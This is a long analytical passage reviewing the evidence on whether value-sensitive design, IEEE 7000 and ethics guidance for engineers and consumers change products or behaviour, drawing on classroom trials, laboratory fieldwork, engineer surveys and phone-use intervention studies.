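In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) turned *Judgment Call*, the game in which players review a product as its stakeholders, into a training exercise where students hold an online discussion with AI programs. They divided 45 science and engineering undergraduates into groups of three. Each of the 15 groups also had an AI moderator and three AI participants. One participant stressed care for others, one duty and one practicality.

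The groups discussed a smart lens with a tiny camera that records its wearer's memories. They listed the people it would affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, picked out the main problems and proposed solutions. Before and after the session, the students rated their own ethical sensitivity by responding to statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions".

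Seo and colleagues report that the system raised these ratings. But students who have just spent an hour discussing the consequences of a technology will naturally feel more able to identify them. All the groups used the system, so the ratings also can't show whether it worked better than the original cards, a good teacher or an hour's conversation without AI. A stronger test would be to give the students an unrelated design task a month later, without mentioning ethics, and see whether they noticed the people their design might harm.

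There is some reason to doubt that they would. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi, which found that, when making decisions, few students in a computing ethics course referred to the ethical theories they had learned. Classroom trials also can't easily test a whole framework. Gammon and colleagues note that most courses can't fit in all of VSD's stages, and that students seldom get to survey real stakeholders or see a design in use.

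### From an idea to a changed product

None of these experiments followed an idea into a finished product. Take the student's worry that a smart teddy bear might make a child less courageous. To help any child, it would have to survive several more steps:

1. Somebody turns the worry into a requirement, for example that the bear goes quiet after twenty minutes.
2. A manager keeps the requirement, although a bear that talks all day might sell better.
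3. Engineers build the feature and it works.
4. Parents leave it switched on.
5. Children who own the bear turn out braver than they would have been with a bear that never stops talking.

Ideas can be lost at any of these steps. If half survive each one, only one in 32 gets through all five, so a team that starts with 18 ideas ends up with about half of one on average. These proportions are invented to illustrate why three times as many ideas need not bring three times the benefit. The number of ideas might not matter at all if a company has the budget for only two changes and any method would have found the best two.

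Bednar and Spiekermann measured what happens before the first step. Their students also suggested product features to address each value, but nobody built them. Winkler measured requirements, which belong to the first step, but his participants had not used a full framework to produce them. McNamara and colleagues studied decisions like those people face at the second step, but measured only what participants intended to do in an imaginary company, with no boss present. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of 22 respondents who put deadlines first reported that real deadlines can get in the way of ethical considerations.

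### Building the same software twice

Winkler thinks the only convincing way to evaluate the frameworks at present is to have teams develop the same software in parallel, each with a different framework, and compare the effects of the finished products. He says nobody has done this. It would cost too much, and researchers would find it almost impossible to control other influences, such as the skills, motivation and commitment of the people involved.

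Randomly assigning many teams to each method, as in the imagined trial of the tracking app, would solve much of the second problem but add to the cost. A trial would need about 64 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It would need about 17 per method to have the same chance of detecting a difference of a whole standard deviation, which would be a remarkable success for any design method.

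The comparison should include three groups. One would work as usual. The second would get extra time and a plain instruction to list the people the product might help or harm. The third would get the same extra time and use a full framework, such as VBE with its three questions and chain of requirements. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the framework or simply from having more time to think about harm.

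Researchers would also have to record what happened at each step, not only whether people ended up better off. They would count the harms each team identified, the requirements it wrote in response, and the features that remained at release. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would assess the requirements and products. If the framework group had more ideas but released the same features, the problem would lie with managers, budgets or deadlines. If it released different features but users were no better off, the ideas might have been poor.

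With three groups, such a trial would need around 50 finished products to detect a very large difference and nearly 200 to detect a moderate one. A cheaper trial could stop at working prototypes and let users try several without knowing how the teams had designed them. It would show whether people outside the design team prefer the prototypes that come from longer lists of values, though not what a company would sell.

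## Observation and surveys of professionals at work

A student who worries about a smart teddy bear can write the worry down and hand it in, but an engineer with the same worry must also deal with a deadline, a manager and colleagues who may think it is somebody else's problem. Several researchers have joined design teams to see what happens to such worries at work, and others have questioned engineers and designers about them.

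### Values levers in a phone-sensing laboratory

From 2008 to 2011 Katie Shilton worked in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose engineers wrote phone software to collect data about people and their habits, such as the routes cyclists took. She was there both to study the team and to speak up for privacy, consent, equity and "forgetting" (not keeping data for ever). She took more than 200 hours of field notes at the laboratory over two years and interviewed 30 members of the team. *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011) describes what she saw, and *That's Not An Architecture Problem!* (Shilton, 2015) compares it with a later project.

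Shilton uses the term "values lever" for a routine that gets engineers talking about values and treating them as part of the job. In one of the most effective, team members tested one another's apps on their own phones, mainly to look for bugs, and found out how much the data revealed about them. The laboratory's director shared her location with anyone who wanted it, but said she wouldn't answer questions about her mood truthfully if colleagues would see the answers. Another senior member used a location app only briefly because he didn't want his whereabouts to be available.

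Working with statisticians had a similar effect, because they kept asking what the data meant. One warned that the software might encourage people to "chase noise" if it drew conclusions from a single week. His concern was technical, but such concerns led to debates about how to represent, share and protect people's data.

Treating a value as a technical puzzle also helped. One graduate student had no interest in privacy while it seemed to be about security protocols, but found it exciting once it meant giving people control over their data. The student became the lead developer of the laboratory's privacy software, including the Personal Data Vault, where people could store the data from their phones and decide what to share.

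Feedback from users was less reliable. People with HIV, whom the team consulted about a health app, had firm and detailed views on who could ask them about sex or drugs, and for what purpose. The cyclists, however, seldom mentioned privacy, and some developers concluded that users didn't care about it. Shilton and Anderson point out in *Blended, not Bossy* that the cyclists had seen only the app's screens, which didn't show that somebody could share, steal or sell a record of where they lived and worked. The team may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion even though it had consulted users, as VSD recommends.

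The university's ethics board, which had to approve research on people, had the least obvious influence. Engineers thought its members didn't understand the technology. One student complained that the board had approved the most invasive project he could think of and objected only that the team wasn't keeping some forms in a locked cabinet. The engineers came to see ethics approval as paperwork and left much of it to a staff member.

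### What changed in the laboratory

The team did change some of the software. It added filters for sharing data, limited how long data was kept, made battery-use records anonymous and began building the vault. Shilton's standard was fairly demanding, since she looked for changes in the technology as well as in what people said about it.

Deadlines were the main obstacle. Students had to publish before their rivals, and they considered a prototype "functional" if it could collect data, even if it couldn't yet protect or delete that data. One student said that a project had dropped the vault and was sending data straight from the phone to the database. A staff member on another project said that full security would have to wait for the second prototype. The cycling app, along with any protection it offered, ended for lack of outside funding.

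Shilton recognised that her own presence was helping to move responsibility for ethical decisions away from the engineers. They were glad to have somebody who understood ethics, and one postdoctoral researcher called it a "relief that we don't have to think about it". A team can therefore produce better software while its members learn to leave values to a specialist, and they may have little to guide them when the specialist's grant ends.

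She was also the advocate, the observer and the analyst, so it is hard to separate her influence from that of the levers. Engineers knew what she cared about when she interviewed them, and she says they couldn't be expected to be completely honest about her work. The evidence on testing and statisticians is stronger, because both were part of the laboratory's routine without her. But most of the laboratory's leaders already cared about privacy and social justice, and a different laboratory might have treated the same discoveries as a nuisance.

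### The same levers further from users

Shilton tried the idea again with a team that was redesigning the basic technology of the internet. Between 2011 and 2014 she took notes for more than 50 hours and interviewed 13 people. Testing prompted discussion here too, when staff who had put experimental webcams in their office realised that the new network would copy the pictures to many servers. A legal scholar's talk on wiretapping started a debate about whether the design should make it easier for the government to listen in.

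When Shilton raised privacy or equity, engineers often replied that these were problems for the people who would write applications. This was partly understandable, since almost anybody might use the network for almost anything. Prototype applications also arrived too late, in the third year, after the team had made decisions about routing and naming data that affected people's privacy and access. Team members worked at ten universities and had few of the casual conversations that had helped in Los Angeles.

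In comparing the two projects, Shilton counted a lever as successful if it opened a discussion of ethics. This is a lower standard than changing the product, and much lower than benefiting users. Still, the testing lever is cheap enough for almost any company to try. For example, the makers of the school tracking app could let their colleagues track them for a weekend before they ask a thirteen-year-old to let her parents track her.

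### Two values advocates outside the university

In *Values and Pragmatic Action*, Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009) report that each of them served as what they call a "values advocate", a role like Shilton's, in a project outside the academic laboratory. Neither got the results they had hoped for.

Seven carmakers and the US Department of Transportation were developing a system that would let cars warn one another of danger, and Zimmer tried to influence its design. Each car would broadcast a message ten times a second, possibly with its location, speed and an identifier, so anybody who collected the messages might learn where a driver went. Zimmer talked to managers and engineers, read their technical papers and circulated his findings. Some designers thought encryption already solved the privacy problem, while others didn't think there was one. The project rejected some methods that might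 have protected privacy better, apparently because of cost and efficiency. Working groups cancelled their privacy workshops, and staff changes and legal worries made it hard to keep working with sympathetic designers. Zimmer reports that awareness of privacy increased somewhat but the design didn't change.

Manders-Huits had a better start, because a Dutch project had invited her and other ethicists to join. The project aimed to let organisations share user profiles, so that an online bookshop, for example, could help a film rental company guess what a customer would like to watch. She went to design meetings and identified points where the system could protect privacy, but the ethicists found it hard to turn values into requirements that engineers could build. New managers who were less committed to the ethical work then took over, and they dropped it to get the project back on schedule.

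Neither account gives the duration of the advocate's work. Manders-Huits and Zimmer think the setting was decisive, since the best-known successes, including the cookie project, came from academic teams that already wanted to design for values. Their explanation is plausible, but two failures are too few to establish it. The cases show that inviting an advocate onto a project does not ensure success. VBE's chain of requirements might have helped the Dutch ethicists translate values into design requirements, but VBE also relies on committed managers, whom that project lost.

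Shilton and Anderson recommend that a values advocate lead by teaching the rest of the team about values and arguing for particular choices. An advocate who only advises may have "little more than token input" on the design, and one who gives orders may provoke resistance. The advice is sensible, but neither of their cases tested it, and managers in a hurry could remove a leader too. Shilton and Anderson add that the role is expensive, and that the advocate may limit the values a team considers or become elitist about them.

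### Social scientists and laboratory decisions

In a related technique from responsible innovation, which Stilgoe and colleagues list under reflexivity, a social scientist works alongside researchers in their laboratory. Erik Fisher has led collaborations of this kind. As Shilton and Anderson describe it, his method aims to bring out concerns that the scientists already have, even if they haven't voiced them. This avoids one of the advocate's problems, because scientists are less likely to dismiss their own worries as an outsider's obsession.

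Fisher says he meant the method to describe more than to prescribe, but accepts that making decisions more transparent to the people who make them is itself an intervention. A chemist who has to explain to a visitor why she chose a toxic solvent may notice that she has no good reason. If she then switches to another, the visitor's questions are a likely cause, but she might have switched anyway. Only a comparison with similar laboratories that had no visitor could show how often that happens.

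Official records of responsible innovation are a poor substitute for observing how people make decisions. An evaluation of Horizon 2020 that counted only open-access papers and school visits would show how well projects complied with the programme, but would give little evidence of whether researchers had begun to question their own work.

### What engineers say about privacy

Fieldwork covers only a few teams, so it can't show how common their difficulties are. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) reports about seven and a half hours of interviews with four senior engineers and two heads of academic software groups. It also reports results from a survey of 124 engineers recruited through the mailing list of a conference on new computing technology. About three quarters were professional engineers and the rest doctoral students.

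The researchers used "privacy engineering" to mean collecting less personal data, limiting who receives it, telling users what happens to it and giving them a real choice.

| What the engineers reported | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|
| Find privacy engineering useless | 10% |
| Do not like doing it | 40% |
| Feel responsible for it | 63% |
| Could build in privacy mechanisms if they wanted to | 66% |
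| Lack the knowledge to do so | 26% |
| Lack the autonomy to do so | 52% |
| Work for an organisation that expects it of them | 62% |
| Do not see time as a problem | 22% |

The gap between knowledge and autonomy is the most useful result for judging the three frameworks. A method that teaches engineers to recognise values and turn them into features could help the quarter who lack knowledge, but it would do much less for the half who lack autonomy unless it also changed what their managers allow. VBE at least tries to involve those managers, although the company must first choose to adopt it.

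The interviews suggest attitudes that these percentages don't show. Of the 243 comments about privacy, 188 were negative, sceptical or pessimistic, and several people contradicted themselves. The two interviewees who said they felt responsible for privacy both denied it at another point. One said that if he didn't develop a system, somebody else would. Others said the responsibility lay with users, colleagues or the company. Interviewees also found lawyers hard to work with, and several thought engineers could do little until the law was settled, though Europe had had a data protection directive since 1995.

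Bednar and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands, which Szekely published in 2011. Most said that if they disagreed with a decision about privacy, they would say so but still carry it out. Objecting in this way is a small form of individual practice, and it leaves the product unchanged.

These are all engineers' reports about themselves, and nobody checked them against the software the engineers had built. Some engineers may have blamed their employers for choices they made themselves. Many worked in research, where commercial pressure may be weaker, so the survey doesn't represent the average software company well. The interviews took place before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, and more employers may expect privacy work now.

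Even so, the complaints seem persistent. In 2003, Langheinrich and Lahlou found engineers saying that privacy was "not yet necessary" for a prototype, or was not something they had to deliver. Bednar and colleagues heard very similar remarks about fifteen years later. Langheinrich worked on both studies, but they questioned different people, so the comparison can't rule out that some engineers changed their views. It gives little sign, though, that the profession as a whole did.

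### When an engineer objects

An engineer can also feel responsible and speak up without changing anything. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company and whom Wong met in 2018. She and her colleagues learned that a client who wanted help with its software was involved in harming migrant families at the border. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter explaining their objections.

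Francine's immediate manager was supportive, but a chief officer told them, in effect, to do their jobs, arguing that if they could refuse this client, anyone might stop work over personal values. The company eventually hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine was glad that she didn't have to do the work herself, but frustrated that the company had not dealt with the harm. She had acted as the organizers of a values workshop might hope, but her refusal did not stop the company from helping the client.

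Wong concludes that researchers have concentrated too much on tools for individual workers, and should also try to change the "infrastructures" around them, meaning the procedures, relationships, standards and laws that determine what those workers can do. For instance, companies could redesign their existing privacy reviews, user research and risk assessments to make decisions more open or involve more people in them. To take an invented example, a company like Francine's might require a written answer to any ethical objection and let staff appeal to someone outside the sales team, though a determined executive could still dismiss the objection in writing.

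*Infrastructures* is mainly a conceptual argument, and one story can't show how often objections fail. But the story is consistent with the survey, in which many engineers had the skill to protect privacy but lacked the authority. *Ethics as a rare bird* (Lee, Gans and colleagues, 2019), a study of academic engineering laboratories, also argues that engineering ethics cannot be reduced to the ethics of individual engineers.

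### Designers who use generative AI

Designers have recently also had to make decisions as users of AI. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held online workshops between May and July 2025 with 15 designers and design researchers in the United States, Canada and South Korea. Participants discussed invented situations, such as a management order to use AI or a client with strict rules. Fourteen also gave individual interviews, where they could say things they might not want to say in front of colleagues.

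The designers wanted to save time but worried about losing skills and about what their work would be worth. Within teams, they had to decide who was responsible for work produced with AI and whether it was rigorous enough. Company rules and norms limited their choices. A parent with a tracking app faces some of the same considerations, since the app is convenient now but may affect later habits, and the decision is only partly the parent's. Guidance on such decisions might also help designers, and writing it for them could be good practice for writing it for others.

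Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, watched 18 designers work on a set task and then interviewed them. Each designer chose one value and had 20 minutes to invent an AI product for other designers, with the help of a generative AI tool. The designers were better at noticing possible harms than at saying how a product would fulfil their chosen value. They also worried that assumptions built into the AI tool would end up in the product. For example, if the tool is biased towards efficiency, everything people design with it may be too.

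This suggests that busy designers may find it easier to start by asking "who could this hurt?" than "which values should this serve?" However, the task did not follow the full VSD method, and no comparison group worked without AI. Twenty minutes may also be too short to work out how a product would promote dignity, whereas designers can spot a glaring fault at once. Neither study tested whether the designers worked differently once they were back in their jobs.

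### Early adopters of IEEE 7000

Some organisations have used the standard behind VBE. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* is an interview with Fritz Fahringer, who leads datahub.tirol, a data-sharing service for businesses, researchers and public bodies in the Austrian region of Tirol. His team worked with people from government, municipalities and tourism to agree on values such as fairness, transparency and control over one's own data, and translated these into system requirements. Certified "ambassadors" for the method now work in municipalities, government and industry. The project and its consultant won an Austrian consulting award for ethics and social responsibility in 2025.

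IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* also includes an interview with Svenja Schröder of msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. Her company is building administrative software with an AI assistant for a large private provider of training and apprenticeships. It held a series of workshops based on the standard before development went far, and Schröder says the client valued the chance to discuss its worries openly.

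| Project | What the adopter reports | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| datahub.tirol | More trust, and less legal and reputational risk | Members' trust and the number of complaints, compared with a similar data service that did not use the standard |
| msg Plaut | Early detection of risks, trust from the works council, acceptance by users | Problems that staff and learners report after a year with the finished software, compared with a similar project |

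Neither interview includes results like those in the last column. Both adopters have reasons to be positive because Fahringer is promoting his service and Schröder's company sells this kind of work. IEEE publishes the standard. The award shows that a jury was impressed but doesn't show that anybody's data is safer. At msg Plaut the software was still in development, so "acceptance by users" can only mean that people accepted the plans.

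Fahringer also says that it is too late to add ethics once a system exists. That is a good reason to hire a consultant early, but the claim is too strong, as Apple's later changes to the iPhone's location settings show.

The most promising detail is probably the works council, which employees elect to represent them. Stakeholder representatives in value-based engineering can usually only advise, but a works council can bargain with the employer. If the software changed in response to the council's concerns, it would be useful to know whether this was because of the workshops or the council's bargaining power.

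### Conditions and causes

In these studies, professionals were more likely to raise or act on values under some conditions than others. Those conditions may not be the cause, because each association has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Condition | Where it appeared | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers try the technology on themselves | Both of Shilton's projects | Shilton was there to encourage discussion |
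| The team includes other disciplines | Both of Shilton's projects | In Los Angeles, larger and better-funded teams also had more meetings |
| Managers support the work | The Los Angeles laboratory, and the Dutch project until its managers changed | Supportive managers may have had less commercial pressure |
| A person feels responsible | The survey of 124 engineers | People with more control over a product may feel more responsible for it |

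The Dutch project comes closest to a before-and-after test of management support, because the team stayed the same when new managers arrived and the ethical work stopped. But the project was also behind schedule, so the old managers might have stopped it too.

The evidence of a causal effect is stronger for testing. An engineer carries a tracking app for a weekend, sees what it reveals and raises the matter at the next meeting. These steps follow closely on one another, and engineers themselves made the connection. This is reasonable evidence that testing starts conversations, but weaker evidence that it leads to better features, because those also needed time, money and a leader's approval.

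A large company could run an experiment without building any product twice. It could pick half its teams at random and have their members use their own prototypes for a week. Six months later, reviewers who didn't know which teams had taken part could compare the privacy features in all the teams' products. The company could test a written right of reply for objectors in the same way, which would also show whether managers can change what an engineer like Francine achieves.

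How long any change lasts is less clear, because Shilton's published accounts of the Los Angeles laboratory don't cover its students' later jobs, and the engineers answered the survey only once. A student who learned to distrust a location app in 2010 may still try every new tracker on herself first, or she may now leave such checks to her employer's privacy department.

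## Guidance written for individual users, and whether it works

Several writers have tried to help people check new devices at home, where they have no privacy department to do it for them. Some of this advice meets all four conditions of direct guidance. There is much less evidence that reading it changes what people do.

### Lists of questions

L. M. Sacasas, who directs a Christian study centre and writes about technology, published 41 questions on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He thought products already had a moral dimension, and was responding to Om Malik, a technology writer who thought it was time to add one. To find that dimension, Sacasas suggested asking what habits a technology will instil, what it will encourage its user to ignore, and what other people had to do to make it available.

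Sacasas gives readers questions and leaves the answers to them, but the questions still imply a view of the good life, in which people pay attention to the place where they live, accept limits and feel responsible for their neighbours. This view probably comes partly from his background. In an interview with Davis, in *What Are People For*, he traces his interest in technology to his time as a theology student, when he read a book about Christians who profess a faith that barely affects their daily lives. Someone who thinks a good life has as few limits as possible could answer the same questions very differently.

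The list is a rare case of advice for users that reached designers. When Sacasas reposted it in *The Questions Concerning Technology*, a post in his newsletter The Convivial Society, he mentioned that some developers and programmers had printed it out and put it up at work.

One reader of the original post imagined busy people replying that "no one has time for this". Another doubted that anybody could know in advance how a tool would affect their friendships or their sense of time, and wanted ways to try things out without treating them as inevitable. The second objection is more serious and is a household version of Collingridge's dilemma, but a buyer could partly address it by noting the last date for returning the device.

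A longer list circulates under the name of Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, but he may not have written it. Geez's *Jacques Ellul’s 76 Reasonable Questions to Ask About Any Technology* notes that the date and place of first publication are unconfirmed. Turning Away from Technology's *78 Reasonable Questions to Ask About Any Technology* credits a slightly longer version to the participants in two conferences in 1993 and 1994. A blogger at The New Atlantis suspects that members of a Jacques Ellul Society wrote the list, while a post republished by the P2P Foundation says that the 78 questions derive from 76 by Ellul. The attribution to the conferences is the most specific, but these sources don't establish who wrote the list.

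The questions reflect an admiration for small communities, craft and repair, and a distrust of transnational corporations. Some are excellent for a shopper, such as whether an ordinary person can repair the product and whether it is ugly. Others would take a research team months to answer, such as what the product's full cost is and whether it preserves biodiversity. The list doesn't indicate which questions to start with.

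Ellul might have expected little from such a list. *Confronting the Technological Society*, published in The New Atlantis, describes his argument that people had lost control of "technique", meaning all the rational methods they use to make activities more efficient, even if they could still govern individual technologies. On this view, a careful shopper can choose a better device but can't do much about the society that produces it.

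### Habits and virtues

The French philosopher Michel Puech, in *Ordinary Technoethics*, has little faith in general principles. He has worked as a corporate consultant, and describes employees who pin the company's ethics charter to the wall, sigh and carry on as before. He thinks people learn ethics as they learn their mother tongue, by living among others who practise it and by trial and error. His advice is therefore about what he calls "micro-actions". He tells readers to take out their earphones when somebody speaks to them, to stay off Facebook ("just don't connect, ever"), and to choose a pay-as-you-go phone contract over an unlimited one that comes with a new handset every year.

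Puech bases this advice on two values: satiety, which is being able to have enough, and frugality, which is caring about satiety. He describes the good life as modest, attentive and self-reliant, drawing on Seneca, Confucianism and Buddhism. Most of his suggestions cost nothing and take a few seconds. But he hopes for "a shift from the political to the ethical", which makes it easy to object that his advice to users shifts blame away from companies.

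Shannon Vallor, another philosopher, is more concerned with character than with particular actions. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that nobody can foresee what new technologies will do over the coming decades, so people need traits that will help them whatever happens. She proposes twelve, including honesty, self-control, courage, empathy and a practical wisdom about technology, and wants people to develop them through practice and self-examination. Like Puech, she draws on Confucian and Buddhist thought as well as Greek philosophy. She thinks living well means flourishing together with other people, including people far away. Self-control and empathy are useful to somebody choosing a phone, but they aren't enough to decide which phone to choose or whether to have one.

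Brouwer and Galletly also want users to develop character, not just follow rules. They tell users to ask whether something is right even when it is possible and legal, and their ideal is a responsible, respectful and transparent digital citizen. Their best example is software that animates old photographs. It may add movements the person in the photograph never made, and a dead relative can't consent. Brouwer and Galletly leave users to decide whether to use it, but give no criteria. A grandson who wants to animate his grandmother's wedding photograph could at least ask himself whether she would have liked the animation, and show it to her children before posting it.

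| Guidance | Addressee | Decision | Steps or criteria | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacasas's 41 questions | Anyone using a technology | Whether and how to use it | Criteria, but no way to weigh them | Mainly thought, though some facts are hard to find |
| The "Ellul" list | Anyone | What to think of a technology | Criteria, but no way to weigh them | Often research that few people could do |
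| Puech | People with everyday devices | Several, such as which phone contract to choose | Specific steps | A small change of habit |
| Vallor | Everyone | None in particular | Traits to practise | Years of effort |
| Brouwer and Galletly | Users | One example, the animated photograph | One general question | Thought |

Puech's practical suggestions and most of Sacasas's questions qualify as direct guidance. Vallor's virtues and the proposal for user ethics are closer to moral education, which may be worth having but differs from advice on a decision.

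### Six questions about a video doorbell

Suppose a woman whose parcels keep disappearing is thinking of buying a video doorbell, which films people at her door and sends the pictures to her phone. Six of Sacasas's questions, slightly shortened, could help her:

- **What habits will it instil?** She may start looking at her phone whenever something moves outside. She could turn off the movement alerts and keep the one for the bell.
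- **What will it encourage me to notice?** Mostly strangers. After a few weeks of watching clips of them, she may feel that the street has become more dangerous when nothing has changed.
- **What does it require of people who have to deal with me?** The postal worker must appear on camera to do the job, and so must a friend who drops in.
- **What risks does it create for others, and have they consented?** If the camera covers the neighbours' front door, it records when they go out. She could ask them first, or point it at her own step.
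- **What if everyone used it as I do?** One camera films a doorstep, but forty could film everybody's walk to the bus stop.
- **Can I undo the consequences?** She can take the doorbell down in a few minutes, but may not be able to recall recordings that somebody else has copied. Before buying, she should find out where the company stores them and how to delete them.

Another of the 41 questions, whether the money could be better spent, might lead her to a lockable parcel box, which would protect her deliveries without filming anyone.

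Within half an hour, she has a setting to change, a conversation to have with the neighbours and a cheaper alternative to consider. She still can't tell from the questions how many stolen parcels would justify recording the neighbours, which is the same gap that value sensitive design leaves. This gap matters less when she is weighing two of her own interests, because she knows her priorities, than when she alone makes a choice that also disadvantages the neighbours.

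### Trials in which people reflect

No trial seems to have tested whether people given a list like Sacasas's buy or use anything differently. The closest evidence is about phones and social media, where software can measure what people do.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 269 adolescents aged 13 to 17. An app recorded their social media use for two weeks. For the next four weeks, it also interrupted them in one of three ways when they opened a social media app.

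| Group | What the app did | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Asked, every fifth time, why they were opening social media and how they felt | Negligible |
| Planning | Asked, every time, how long they meant to stay, and reminded them if they stayed longer | 31% less |
| Waiting | Made them wait six seconds every time | 36% less |

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports slightly larger reductions of 33.8% for planning and 38.0% for waiting, and no significant change from reflection.

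Reflection did poorly, but the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the reflection prompt appeared only a fifth as often as the other two. It also asked about reasons and feelings rather than values. The planning prompt is arguably closer to guidance, since it made the teenagers set an aim and then reminded them of it. The waiting group received no guidance and cut its use at least as much, so much of the benefit may come from the pause.

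Information about one's own behaviour has a small effect that soon fades. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), 16 volunteers received notifications showing how long they had spent on their apps. Their average use fell by 6%, from about 41.5 hours a week to 39. A week after the notifications stopped, it had risen to over 42 hours. The study had no comparison group, and an ordinary busy week could explain a drop of this size.

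*Impact of health education on internet addiction, internet use time* summarises a much larger trial by Otsuka and colleagues (2023), which tested something closer to a course in self-examination with 5,101 school students. About half attended ten weekly sessions of ten minutes, in which they assessed their own internet use, discussed its advantages and disadvantages, kept a diary and planned changes. Two months after the course, they did not differ significantly from the other students in either internet addiction scores or time online. With so many participants, the trial should have detected any substantial average effect. But the sessions were short, and many of the students may not have wanted to change.

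Two studies brought in values explicitly. *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) reports two experiments with 2,733 American high school students. Some read a message that presented control over social media as a matter of autonomy and social justice. Immediately afterwards, they were more motivated to control their use than students who read a conventional message or none, and the effect was stronger for girls. In the second experiment, they were also more aware of "addictive" designs three months later. These are changes in attitude. The researchers chose both the values and the conclusion, so the message was closer to persuasion than to reflection.

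*TypeOut* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) came closer to asking people about their own values. The researchers recruited people in China who scored high on a test of smartphone addiction and wanted to cut down. Participants spent ten minutes writing about personal values and picked the ones that mattered to them from a list. They then tried three kinds of interruption over ten weeks, in varying order, with two weeks of each followed by a week's break. The interruptions appeared when participants opened apps they had chosen in advance.

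In the full version, users had to type a sentence about one of their values, such as "I value health", and another about what they could do instead, such as sleeping early. The other two versions separated the typing from the message.

| Before entering the app, participants had to | Times they turned back | Total app use, compared with the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Type sentences about a value and an alternative activity | 57% | 25% less |
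| Type random number words | 49% | 9% less |
| See the sentences and press a button | 21% | 1% less |

Showing people their values barely changed how long they used their phones. Having them type meaningless words reduced use a little, and having them type sentences about their values reduced it considerably more. This is the best available evidence that including values in a pause can reduce phone use more than the pause alone.

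The study by Xu and colleagues still leaves some doubt about what the values contributed. It didn't compare the sentences with meaningful text about something else, and the part about sleeping early may have caused most of the effect. The list was also limited to seven values that experts and phone users had linked to overuse, including self-control, persistence and responsibility. Someone who valued friendship most might have reflected sincerely and decided to message people more.

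Of the 65 people who started, eight dropped out, and the researchers excluded three more for skipping most of the interruptions. Excluding those three probably made the method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary life. Phone use in the break weeks did not differ significantly from phone use in the first week, so two weeks of typing about values had no clear lasting effect. Everyone completed the ten-minute writing exercise before the first measurements, so the study doesn't show whether the exercise changed anything by itself.

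Some reviews are more hopeful. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026) finds encouraging results for approaches that get adolescents to reflect on their use, put small barriers in the way of habitual scrolling, or teach digital skills. *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology* describes school mindfulness programmes that lowered addiction scores and improved self-control. It also describes a combination of mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy that reduced young adults' phone use, though the gains weakened later. These programmes train people over several weeks, so they are closer to Puech's idea of ethics as a skill than to a list that somebody reads once. But they are designed to treat problem use, so they don't suit most people who are choosing a product such as a doorbell.

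*The effects of values-based digital microinterventions on mental health and valued living* is the plan for a randomised trial that may provide better evidence about values. Some participants will do short values exercises on their phones, either in writing or with the help of photography, and a control group will do none. The trial will measure mental health and whether people live by their values, but not how they use their devices.

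### What restriction trials can add

Trials that limit people's use test a different approach, in which participants follow a rule set by someone else. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, 71 Flemish students enrolled and four dropped out. The group told to keep social media to 30 minutes a day for two weeks showed no mental health benefit compared with students who carried on as usual. Nobody asked the students what they wanted from social media, so the result does not count against reflection.

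Such trials can still show what a person would lose by following a piece of advice. In interviews for the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), teenagers said that restrictions cut them off from group chats and plans, particularly because their friends had none. Puech's advice never to connect would have the same drawback for a fifteen-year-old whose football team arranges everything on Snapchat, though the drawback would be smaller if the whole team followed the advice.

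### Habit and persuasive design

Sceptics can argue that all this guidance requires deliberate thought, while people often use social media out of habit. The Danish teenagers typically opened Snapchat 25 times a day, too often to consult 41 questions each time. Companies also design their products to encourage quick, habitual use. *How do Norwegian adolescents experience the role of social media*, which draws on interviews with adolescents who wished they were less preoccupied with social media, recommends that efforts to regulate it involve parents, teachers, policy makers and the companies rather than rely on self-regulation.

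The trials support part of this argument. A school course in reflection had no measurable effect on average, and people returned to their usual habits when reminders stopped. In the TypeOut study, participants had not typed a word in 85% of the cases where they turned back. The prospect of typing evidently put them off, although they may have glanced at the sentence first.

But the trials also show that habits are easier to interrupt than the sceptics suggest. A six-second wait cut social media use by about a third for four weeks. The planning prompt worked best for teenagers with low self-control, who might be expected to be the hardest to help. They reduced their use by 36%, compared with 25% for those with high self-control. The teenagers reported no loss of satisfaction or social connection.

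The timing of reflection seems to matter a great deal. *Compass* (2026), which reviews earlier work on the subject, concludes that reflection is most effective in the context of the behaviour it is meant to change, but that overly intrusive prompts cause frustration and resistance. One practical way to apply this is to think once, when you have time, about what you want from an app, and then install something that makes you pause each time you open it. The pause then has a purpose, which is to remind people of a decision they tend to forget. The trials don't show how many people would take this advice, because the Danish teenagers installed the app at the researchers' request and Xu and colleagues recruited only people who already wanted to cut down.

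Habit is also a weaker objection to advice about buying things. The woman with the missing parcels has no doorbell habit yet, and she can take a week to decide. So failed attempts to change how people scroll are poor evidence that questions wouldn't change what she buys or how she sets it up, though there is also no good evidence that they would.

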